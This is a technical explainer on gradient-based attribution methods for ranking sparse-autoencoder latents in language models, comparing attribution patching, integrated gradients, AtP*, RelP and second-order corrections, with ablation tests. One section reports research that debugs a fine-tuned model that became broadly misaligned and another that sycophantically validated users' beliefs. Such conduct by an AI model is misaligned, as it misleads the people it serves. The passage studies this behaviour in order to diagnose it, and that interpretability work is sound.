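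The savings grow with the number of components. When Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching*, he estimated that it would score every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster than exact tests. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since one could first test each head at all positions together and then test only the important heads position by position. Exact testing is impractical for single neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large Google DeepMind model.

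They recommend using the estimate as a filter, ranking all components by the size of their scores and then testing them exactly from the top down. Templeton and colleagues often chose which latents to ablate this way. Exact testing catches latents that scored too high, but it misses those that wrongly scored near zero, because they are never tested. For this reason, Nanda considers false negatives much worse than false positives.

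### From patching to sparse latents

Multiplying a value by its gradient is an older way to explain a neural network's output. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) credits it to papers from 2014 and 2016. When applied to a language model's input, the method scores each prompt token by the dot product of the token's embedding and its gradient.

Nanda applied the same arithmetic to activations inside the model to approximate activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one prompt's run into another's. The change in activation is the difference between the two runs, so the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, the estimates agreed well with exact patching for attention heads and for the outputs of most layers, but badly for the first MLP and for the residual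 stream as a whole. Nanda expects a linear approximation to work best for small changes, which is encouraging for sparse latents because a single latent typically supplies only a small part of the residual stream.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between attention heads and MLPs, then checked whether the highest-scoring ones matched those that earlier studies had identified as important. On two of three tasks, the match was better than for an established method based on exact patching. The individual scores were much less reliable. In one small model, they correlated only weakly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Attribution can evidently help shortlist important connections even when it estimates their individual effects poorly.

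Marks and colleagues applied the method to latents by treating each latent's activation, and each reconstruction error, as part of the model's computation. If the software computes the error ε as h minus the dictionary's reconstruction, then raising a latent's activation lowers ε by exactly the vector that the latent adds. The two changes cancel, so every latent gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore treat ε as a constant when computing the latents' gradients. Templeton and colleagues used a simpler method, computing the gradient with respect to the residual stream and taking its dot product with each decoder direction.

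The scores within a layer add up, because the residual stream is a sum and the estimate is linear. With a baseline of zero,

gₖ · hₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ(gₖ · dᵢ) + gₖ · b + gₖ · εₖ

The last term is the reconstruction error's attribution, which measures how much of the total the dictionary missed. Researchers can also add the scores of several latents, such as all those concerning California, to estimate the effect of removing them together, although the sum ignores interactions between them. Nanda warns that this doesn't work across layers. If an earlier latent causes a later one to activate, the sum counts the same influence twice.

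### Four latents and one logit difference

Suppose the output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and consider four imaginary latents at the last token of the prompt. In the table, the gradient is gₖ · dᵢ, the change in the logit difference per unit of activation. The baseline is zero.

| Latent | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.4 | +2.0 |
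| B | 10 | 0.02 | +0.2 |
| C | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

B is twice as active as A but has a tenth of A's score, because the logit difference barely changes with B. C suppresses "Mary" relative to "John", so removing it should raise the logit difference by about 1.2. A ranking by activation would put B first and would not show that C lowers the logit difference. If A's baseline is 1 instead of zero, its score falls to (5 − 1) × 0.4, or +1.6, because the comparison is now with a run in which A is still slightly active.

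D has the largest gradient of the four latents but an attribution of zero. Turning it up by one unit would raise the logit difference by about 0.9, more than the same change to any other latent, but D is inactive on this prompt, so it did not help to produce the answer. The gradient estimates the effect a latent could have, whether or not it contributed to this output, which is what the attribution estimates. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) concludes that the two are useful for different purposes. Large gradients help identify latents for steering the model towards an output, while large attributions help explain why the model produced it. For steering, the gradient is only a first guess, because it describes small changes and steering usually makes large ones.

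### Choices that change the answer

The output measure must have a nonzero gradient at the unmodified run, where researchers compute it. Syed and colleagues point out that the gradient of the KL divergence, a common measure of how far an intervention shifts the model's output distribution, is zero there. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unmodified run is at its minimum. Every latent would then get a score of zero, however important it was.

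The choice of comparison token in a logit difference can change how the latents rank. Suppose that one more unit of B raises the logit of "Mary" by 0.50 and that of "John" by 0.48, while one more unit of A raises "Mary" by 0.3 and lowers "John" by 0.1, which gives the gradients in the table. On the logit of "Mary" alone, B would score +5.0 and A only +1.5. In this example, B promotes names in general, so subtracting the logit of "John" removes nearly all of its score. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced the same subtraction for scoring the words of a prompt. Templeton and colleagues mention another option, subtracting the average logit of all tokens in the vocabulary. That average would presumably change little with a latent for names, so B would keep most of its score.

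The baseline value defines what it means for a latent to be absent, a point *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes about attribution in general. In image models, a baseline of zero means black, but black pixels can be part of what a picture shows. Using the average instead is also imperfect, since the average of the ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey. Sparse latents, by contrast, are usually zero, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a baseline of zero throughout.

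For a rare latent, using a mean baseline changes little. If a latent fires on one token in a thousand, with an average activation of 5 when it does, its mean is 0.005. The choice of baseline matters for latents that fire often. A would have a mean of 1 if it fired at 5 on a fifth of all tokens, and the lower score of +1.6 would then reflect only the part of its activation above that mean.

A nonzero baseline can also give a score to an inactive latent. If D's baseline is 1, its attribution is (0 − 1) × 0.9, or −0.9, so the logit difference is lower than it would be if D were at its usual level. This can be useful when a latent's inactivity is part of the explanation, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for declining to answer. On the question about Michael Jordan, a baseline from a prompt about an unknown person would give those latents a score, whereas a baseline of zero would leave them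 out.

Token position matters because both the activation and the gradient vary along the prompt. At the last position, a latent can affect the next-token prediction directly, but at earlier positions it can do so only through attention. When all their prompts follow one template, Marks and colleagues keep positions separate, so a latent on the subject noun and the same latent on the verb count as two components. For ordinary text, where positions don't correspond across examples, they sum each latent's scores over all positions in an example and then average over examples. This sum can hide opposing effects, since a latent that scores +2.0 on one word and −1.5 on another totals +0.5.

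Averaging over prompts raises the same problem. A latent that scores +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest has a signed average of zero, although it matters on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each score before averaging, as do Syed and colleagues. The resulting average does not distinguish a latent that promotes the target from one that suppresses it, and random errors in the scores accumulate instead of cancelling. Marks and colleagues average signed effects and select the components whose average is large, whether positive or negative.

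This cancellation sometimes helps. Nanda found that a constant term in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 point whatever the prompt, a third of the typical logit difference on his task. He recommends pairing each prompt with one in which the names swap roles, so that such preferences cancel out. By the same logic, a latent that always favours "John" would have a signed average near zero over such pairs, so the latents that track which name is correct would stand out, whereas an absolute average would keep both kinds.

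### Scoring whole completions

A single logit difference cannot capture a dishonest or flattering answer, which extends over many tokens, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing score the whole completion. Their team had previously compared a model before and after fine-tuning, shortlisted the latents whose activations differed most, and steered the model with each one. That approach requires two closely related models, while attribution requires only the one that misbehaves. The latents that differ most also may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

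Their output measure is the log-loss L of a completion C, which is minus the log-probability that the model assigns to C after the prompt. They record the activation hₖ in a middle layer at every token of the prompt, and use as baseline the average activation h̄ over a large collection of prompts. The exact effect of a latent would be the rise in L after replacing hₖ · dᵢ, the projection of the activation onto the decoder direction, with the average projection h̄ · dᵢ. Since their dictionaries typically have 2 million latents, they use the first-order estimate

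δᵢₖ = −(gₖ · dᵢ)((hₖ − h̄) · dᵢ)

where gₖ is now the gradient of L. The minus sign is there because the loss falls as the completion becomes more likely. A positive score means that the latent's direction made C more probable.

The formula uses the projection instead of the activation that the encoder computes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing present this as a simplification, but it changes what the score measures. If dᵢ has length one, the projection is

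hₖ · dᵢ = zᵢₖ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼₖ(dⱼ · dᵢ) + b · dᵢ + εₖ · dᵢ

so it contains the latent's own activation together with contributions from every other latent whose direction overlaps with dᵢ, from the constant vector b, and from the reconstruction error. Subtracting the average projection removes the constant part, which is one reason why zero would be a poor baseline here. The other contributions remain. If the projection onto D's direction were 0.5 above average, D would score +0.45 in the earlier example although the encoder leaves it at zero. A latent can thus receive credit for the activity of its neighbours. The projection also has an advantage, since it registers information along dᵢ that the encoder missed or that fell below its threshold.

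They average δᵢₖ over all tokens of the prompt to get one score per latent. This is possible because a latent keeps its meaning across tokens and prompts, whereas scores for different words cannot be averaged together. Averaging should also reduce noise from the prompt's exact wording.

They then sample a second completion C′ that lacks the behaviour of interest from the same prompt, and subtract its attribution from that of C. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ. The subtraction is therefore equivalent to using the log-probability of C minus that of C′ as the output measure, much as a logit difference compares two tokens. Consider a latent whose projection is 3 above average at some token. If its direction raises the log-probability of C by 0.20 per unit and that of C′ by 0.15, it scores +0.60 and +0.45, a difference of 0.15. Such a latent might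 support any fluent answer to the question. Another latent with the same projection might raise C by 0.10 per unit and lower C′ by 0.10. It scores +0.30 and −0.30, a difference of 0.60, so it ranks well above the first latent in the paired comparison despite its lower score for C.

Finally, they average these differences over many pairs, using 35 for a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information and 148 for a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs in an undesirable way. Steering with many of the 100 highest-ranked latents changed the relevant behaviour.

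The misbehaving model wrote all of these completions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that attribution works best on such completions because it is meant to identify what caused an output. If a researcher or another model wrote the text, nothing inside the studied model caused it. The formula still returns numbers, but they indicate which active latents make that text more or less probable, and the model might never have produced it. A gradient doesn't have this problem because it is meant to identify what could make the model produce a text, regardless of who wrote it.

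This argument rests on what attribution means, and they do not test it by comparing sampled completions with ones taken from elsewhere. Using sampled completions also restricts the method to behaviours that appear in samples. They chose prompts to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and a very rare behaviour would supply few pairs of good and bad responses.

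## Correcting the estimate when the network is not linear

A gradient describes how the output measure responds to small changes in a latent's activation, but ablation usually takes the latent all the way to zero. Suppose that the output measure depends on one latent's activation z as

M(z) = 3 tanh(z/2)

Tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, so M levels off at 3. When the latent is 4, M is 2.89, and ablating the latent to zero changes M by −2.89. But the curve is nearly flat at 4, with a slope of 0.106, so the first-order estimate is 0.106 × (−4), or −0.42, about a seventh of the true change.

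This kind of saturation makes an important latent look unimportant. Nearly all of M depends on the latent being active, but weakening its activation slightly would barely change M, and the gradient measures only the effect of that slight weakening. This latent would rank below one with a modest but perfectly linear effect of −0.5, so a shortlist for exact tests could omit the more important latent.

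In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that the first-order estimate was accurate for latents in most of the model, but too small in the first MLP and the early layers of the residual stream. A plausible reason is that a change made that early passes through nearly every layer, so it has more chances to reach a flat part of a nonlinear function.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, measures the slope at several activations between the observed value and the baseline. With N such points z₁ to z_N, the estimated change is

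(z′ − z) × (1/N) Σₖ M′(zₖ)

where z is the observed activation, z′ is the baseline value and M′ is the slope. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the true average slope times the distance equals the true change, so the estimate converges to −2.89 as N grows. The curve need not be nearly straight, as long as there are enough points.

With few points, the estimate depends on where they are placed. Marks and colleagues use ten, as do Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The formula in Marks and colleagues includes the baseline but not the observed activation. For the tanh curve, it uses the slopes at 0, 0.4 and so on up to 3.6, and gives an estimate of −3.17. Arora and colleagues include the observed activation but not the baseline, which would give −2.61. Using the midpoints of the ten intervals gives −2.89.

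Each point requires its own forward and backward pass. To save passes, Marks and colleagues process latents in parallel if none lies downstream of another, as with the latents of one dictionary. The number of passes then grows with the number of points and the number of stages they must process one after another. They consider this manageable because their models are small.

When many latents move together, a latent's score may no longer measure the effect of removing that latent alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists completeness among the properties of integrated gradients, meaning that the scores add up to the total change between input and baseline. Suppose that two latents, each with activation 2, feed into the tanh curve through their sum. If both move to zero together, each gets a score of −1.45, and the scores add up to −2.89, the effect of removing both. But ablating just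 one of them leaves the sum at 2 and changes M by only −0.61, less than half the size of its score.

To estimate single ablations with integrated gradients, researchers would have to move each latent separately. There would then be no reason to use the method, because ablating one latent exactly takes one forward pass, whereas integrated gradients with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate the same number.

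### Repairs for attention and cancellation

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP\*, which corrects two failures of the first-order estimate. One is saturation in attention. When only one key vector changes, the head's attention to that position follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat where the attention weight is close to 0 or 1. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, small changes to the query or key have little effect on where it attends, so the gradient through the attention weights is close to zero, even though a large change could redirect the head entirely.

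Their repair computes this one step exactly. It takes the query or key from the other prompt, recalculates the attention weights, and applies the gradient only to the rest of the network:

estimated change = Σₖ (A′ₖ − Aₖ) ∂m/∂Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the original attention to position k and A′ₖ is the recalculated attention. Applying this correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. It assumes that everything after the attention weights is roughly linear, and it applies only to the queries and keys themselves. A sparse latent influences them from earlier in the network and may affect many heads at once, so correcting its estimate the same way would require recalculating attention weights for every latent.

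The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a latent directly adds 2.00 to the logit difference and later layers subtract 1.80 in response, for a total effect of 0.20. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated indirect effect is −1.98 and the estimated total is 0.02, which is 90% too low.

To disrupt such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the estimate once for each of the L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They combine the results as

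(1/(L − 1)) Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

In a 24-layer model, if the whole indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer gives 2.00 and blocking any other gives 0.02. The combined score is about 0.11, which is half of the true effect but five times the original estimate, so the latent is more likely to be tested. The correction requires L backward passes and loses the sign of the effect, since the formula uses absolute values.

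On Pythia-12B, the attention repair removed most of the false negatives among attention components, and the layer-blocking procedure corrected the ranking of a few neurons that the plain estimate had placed far too low. Layer blocking was less useful when effects were averaged over many prompts, because whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt.

Both repairs can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They replace the activations of random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that do not. From these differences they calculate how large a missed effect could plausibly be. The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, which is not true of components that back each other up.

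### Freezing the nonlinear steps

Relevance patching, or RelP, still needs only one backward pass but changes what that pass computes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining the outputs of neural networks. The estimated change is (z′ − z)ρ.

The coefficient comes from treating each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. In the tanh example, M is 2.89 at an activation of 4, so we can write M as 0.723z and hold 0.723 fixed. Multiplying 0.723 by −4 then gives −2.89, the exact answer. RelP uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the observed point, whereas a gradient uses the slope of the tangent. The curve's flatness at 4 doesn't affect RelP's slope because that slope depends on the curve's height.

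The match is exact here because the baseline is zero and only one latent is an input to the curve. With a baseline of 2, the true change is −0.61, but RelP gives 0.723 × (−2), or −1.45. The plain gradient is closer, at −0.21. RelP also overestimates the change in the example with two latents at 2, where it divides the height of the curve between them. Integrated gradients does the same when both latents move together.

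Transformers need several such rules. RelP holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, and treats the MLP's activation function as a fixed multiplier, much as in the tanh example. Many newer models also multiply two quantities inside each MLP. If these are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but activation times gradient would credit each with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the credit, giving 3 to each. This is right for a latent if both quantities are proportional to it, because the two halves add up to 6. If only one of them is, removing the latent still reduces the product from 6 to 0, but RelP credits the latent with only 3.

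Holding the attention weights constant, as attribution graphs do, leaves out any effect a latent has by changing where a head attends. An ordinary ablation would include this effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching in eight models from four families, using 100 prompts like the one about John and Mary. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also improved the correlation considerably for the residual stream, but less for attention outputs. All three are whole vectors, for which the plain gradient is least accurate.

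The results for sparse latents are more mixed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues selected sets of latents for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues. RelP and ten-step integrated gradients produced similarly faithful sets. RelP did better once the reconstruction errors of the attention and MLP outputs were removed from the sets.

Arora and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, selecting latents on 300 sentence pairs per task and testing them on 40 others. RelP gave slightly better sets of latents for dictionaries trained on MLP outputs, but not for those trained on the residual stream. The gain was larger for MLP neurons. About 200 of them nearly reproduced the behaviour, and removing them nearly eliminated it.

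So for latents, RelP's main advantage is that it needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs ten. Both comparisons score only the selected sets, not the estimates for single latents, and both use a single grammatical task.

### Adding the curvature

Instead of replacing the gradient, one can calculate the leading part of its error and add it back. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang write the exact change in the output measure as

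M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

where a is the component's activation and δ is the change to it. The matrix H, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The remainder Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how quickly the curvature can change along the way. For a latent, δ is (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ.

In the tanh example, the curvature term is −0.82. Adding it to −0.42 gives −1.24, still less than half of the true −2.89, because the slope steepens much faster on the way to zero than it would if the curvature stayed at its value at 4. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at the start of each. With two steps, starting at 4 and 2, the estimates are −0.42 and −2.22, for a total of −2.64. The bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

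Differentiating the dot product of the gradient with δ gives Hδ without constructing the Hessian, which would be enormous. Each step takes one forward and two backward passes. On Pythia-410M, a single step took 2.8 times as long as the plain estimate.

The table applies both approaches to the tanh curve, with the same number of backward passes in each row. The true change is −2.89.

| Backward passes | Integrated gradients, points include observed activation | Integrated gradients, points include baseline | Integrated gradients, midpoints | Second-order steps |
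|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.47 | −4.26 | −2.90 | −1.24 |
| 4 | −2.19 | −3.58 | −2.90 | −2.64 |
| 10 | −2.61 | −3.17 | −2.89 | −2.88 |

With ten passes, the second-order steps do better than either method that includes an endpoint. Midpoints do better still, at least on this smooth curve, and require no second derivatives.

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier corrections failed because they used only the curvature of the nonlinearity next to the component, such as a neuron's own activation function. The error depends on how the whole remaining network responds to the change. Across three models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than those of the uncorrected estimates.

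They count AtP\* among the local repairs. In their reimplementation on Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. One second-order step brought these errors down to 1.0% for heads and 11.7% for neurons. This test measured neurons before their activation function. Measured after it, neurons had errors of only about 4% to begin with, and the correction made little difference.

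### Results from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on seven models from five families, ranging in size from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. They mainly studied attention heads, neurons, and whole MLP or residual-stream vectors, and measured the output by the log-probability of the correct token. They swapped names in the John and Mary sentences and replaced one token with a random one in prompts about facts.

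The table shows part of their results for attention heads. Each error is the average over the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | One gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
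| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

On Pythia-410M, a single second-order step more than doubled the error. The activation changed so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximated the curvature along the rest of the path, and the correction overshot. Smaller steps prevented the overshoot, but the final error was only slightly lower than that of the plain gradient.

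With ten backward passes per head for each method, five second-order steps and ten-point integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang also emphasise that on Pythia-410M their method had an error of 18.0% with 10 passes, while integrated gradients had an error of 18.5% with 35. But integrated gradients had an error of only 17.3% with 10 passes. The comparison therefore reflects the odd behaviour of integrated gradients on this task, where extra points made it worse, more than an advantage of the second-order method.

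The remaining errors on factual prompts are also puzzling. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller, yet on Gemma-2-2B both still had errors of about 41%. Curvature along the path is unlikely to explain so much error, because two different ways of following the path agree so closely. The estimates and the exact test may differ in some other way, such as in what they hold fixed. For now, the correction looks dependable for the name task in most models and much less so for factual recall.

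Better estimates matter most near the cutoff of a ranking. In GPT-2, an attention head that helps detect repeated names ranks seventh of 144 by exact effect. The plain gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have omitted it. One second-order step moved it to 12th. The overall ranking barely changed, but the corrected top 20 contained all 20 heads with the largest exact effects, up from 19.

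The size of the error also depends on the output measure. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the first-order error was 33% on the raw logit, 39% on the logit difference and 41% on the log-probability. The softmax adds its own curvature, so estimates for probabilities have an extra source of error.

An appendix extends the test to sparse latents in layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small. For about 2,500 latents per layer, the second-order step reduced the average error by 81% and 86%. But the plain gradient was already very accurate, and its estimates had correlations above 0.999 with the exact effects. This fits Nanda's expectation that the gradient works best for small changes. Correlations can be high even when the estimates are wrong for a few saturated latents, and two layers of one small model are limited evidence for a general rule.

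Zhang and Wang leave the curvature that the sparse encoder adds to future work. The omission would matter when an encoder lies on the path from the change to the output, for example when researchers trace how one latent activates another. An encoder with a ReLU is especially awkward for a second-order method, because its curvature is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it. If a change switches a latent on or off, neither the gradient nor the curvature at the starting point would show the switch.

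### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend estimating all components with one gradient, flagging the unreliable estimates, and correcting only those. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

A score near zero means curvature has little effect on the estimate, while a score of 1 means it could double the estimate or cancel it. In the tanh example, R is 1.93, well above their usual cutoff of 0.3. The actual error is 5.8 times the estimate, so the high score is warranted, but it understates the error. R is close to the relative error only if the remainder Φ is small compared with the second-order term, and here Φ is twice as large as that term.

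On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of a sample of heads and neurons. The flagged components included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score was much more accurate without the quarter of components with the smallest effects, because it divides by the estimate and is unstable when the estimate is tiny.

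On GPT-2, correcting only the components above a cutoff of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a cutoff of 0.3 selected 7% to 19% of components. Correcting those reduced the median error by 10% to 30%, compared with 72% to 90% for correcting every component.

The saving is smaller than it appears from these figures, because R contains δᵀHδ, the same quantity that a single second-order step adds to the estimate. Anyone who has calculated the score for every component has therefore already calculated the correction, and might as well apply it everywhere. Flagging saves compute only when the correction takes more compute than a single step, as with several second-order steps or an exact ablation.

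Cost is also the main obstacle to using the method on latents one at a time. A second-order step for one latent takes a forward and two backward passes, so ablating that latent exactly is cheaper. The method pays off only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang do this by calculating a single product for all the changes together and reading off each component's share. For latent i, however, that share is

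½ δᵢᵀH(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

which includes the interactions between latent i and every other latent in the sum. Their error bound applies to changing one component alone, where only ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ belongs in the estimate. In the example with two latents feeding the same tanh curve, the shared calculation would double each latent's second-order term.

### Matching the method to the budget

For attention heads and neurons, Zhang and Wang recommend one second-order step in models with 8 billion parameters or more. In smaller models, they consider five second-order steps and ten-point integrated gradients interchangeable, and they suggest ten second-order steps when accuracy matters most. For neurons measured after their activation function, they find one gradient sufficient. They did not compare their method with RelP, so we don't know which is more accurate for a similar amount of computation.

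A single backward pass is enough for a first ranking of sparse latents. The plain gradient is a reasonable choice in the middle and late layers, where it was accurate in the few available tests. RelP takes the same amount of compute and is worth trying on MLP-output dictionaries or when saturation seems likely, unless the latents work mainly by directing attention. Comparing the two rankings takes little extra compute, and a latent that ranks high on only one of them is a good candidate for an exact test.

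When ten or more passes per dictionary are feasible, integrated gradients is better suited to the early layers than a single gradient, which Marks and colleagues found underestimates effects there. If researchers move all latents together, the scores are best read as shares of a joint effect. When a few hundred forward passes are feasible, exact ablation of the highest-ranked latents is preferable to refining their estimates. Ablating a random sample of low-ranked latents gives some indication of what the ranking missed.

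Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, apply this approach to neurons, using RelP to rank those that may help Pythia models match verbs to subjects. They treat the ranking as a source of hypotheses, which they test by replacing the activations of progressively larger groups from the top of the list until a group is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for the behaviour.

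## What happens when the highest-ranked latents are removed

Researchers must ablate the lowest-ranked latents as well as the highest-ranked ones to test an attribution ranking fairly. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 for two prompts to Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a dictionary of about a million latents for the residual stream halfway through the model, and set each active latent to zero at one token position at a time.

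### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

One prompt was `John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels`, and the output measure was the logit of "sad" minus that of "happy". Attribution and ablation ranked the same two latents highest, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking by average activation instead put latents that fire on the start of any text first, followed by the latent for wanting to be alone, one for "be" as in "want to be", and one for the word "alone". The sadness latent was not among them. The researchers infer that the model has partly computed John's mood by the middle layer, but that later layers still use what he said.

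The other prompt was about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", Claude's next most likely single-token capital. The top five latents were the same by attribution and by ablation effect, in slightly different orders. They were the latents for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. They would have been hard to find from activation alone, since the Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the prompt, the California latent the 97th and the Los Angeles latent the 162nd. The ten latents with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attributions, but only three of the ten most active.

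Across both prompts, ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attributions but only 0.12 with activations. Attributions still left about a third of the variance in ablation effects unexplained, and on the Bryant prompt, two of the ten most important latents were missing from the top ten by attribution.

These latents might have ranked high simply because they relate to Bryant. As a control, the researchers asked for the biggest rival of the team he played for, expecting an answer that begins with "Boston" (for the Boston Celtics). The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest ablation effects, followed by latents for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as one would expect if the state matters for finding its capital but not for naming a rival team.

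Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". Other comparison tokens produced less relevant latents, and on some other prompts the leading latents mainly represented the words of the prompt or the coming output, with no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases most of the computation happens before or after the middle layer. They don't report how often this occurred, so the two case studies show what the method can find but not how reliably. They also concede in their abstract that they have no rigorous way to evaluate whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations. An ablation shows that the output depends on a particular vector, but the model could still be computing in quite different units.

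### Verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested whole sets of latents on many sentences in Pythia-70M, a model small enough that they could train dictionaries for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all six layers. The task was to choose between a singular and a plural verb after four kinds of opening. These ranged from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers".

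They first compared the estimated effects with the exact ones on 30 inputs of the last kind, for every latent and reconstruction error at each token position. Integrated gradients considerably improved the estimates in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the single gradient was too small, so they used integrated gradients to select their sets.

On sentences not used to select the components, fewer than 100 components preserved most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. This comparison favours the latents, because the components include reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. When the researchers removed the residual-stream errors, performance dropped severely, and no number of latents fully restored it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* repeated the relative-clause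 experiment on the larger Gemma-2 2B and found that removing these errors completely destroyed performance. The neuron baseline may also have been weak, since Arora and colleagues later concluded that small sets of neurons can also account for a model's behaviour.

Excluding the early layers also raised the sets' scores somewhat. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because latents in earlier layers mostly respond to particular words and the held-out sentences contained different words. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the layers where the single-gradient estimates were worst.

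Ablating only a few of the selected latents eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

For the relative-clause sentences, the researchers also labelled every latent in a smaller set. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb, and a third group promotes one verb form. The labelled account of this 86-component set is easy to follow, but its faithfulness is 0.21, which means that by the study's own measure it explains only about a fifth of the behaviour.

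### Removing what a classifier should not use

Marks and colleagues then used ablation to change a model's behaviour in a way they had chosen in advance. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. Using attribution, the researchers selected 67 latents. They read the texts on which each one fires and the tokens it affects, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of these fires on female-related words in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née".

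They set the 55 latents to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The gender column measures how well the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The last column gives the profession accuracy for the worst-scoring of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
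| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed after reading them | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed by measured effect on gender accuracy | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed by measured effect on gender accuracy | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This experiment tests more than the ranking, because the researchers had to predict from the latents' meanings which ones the classifier could do without. They had no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. The result supports their interpretation of the 55 latents as a group, though some of them may have contributed nothing. The experiment measured the output of a classifier attached to a language model, not the model's own next-token probabilities.

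### One latent or many

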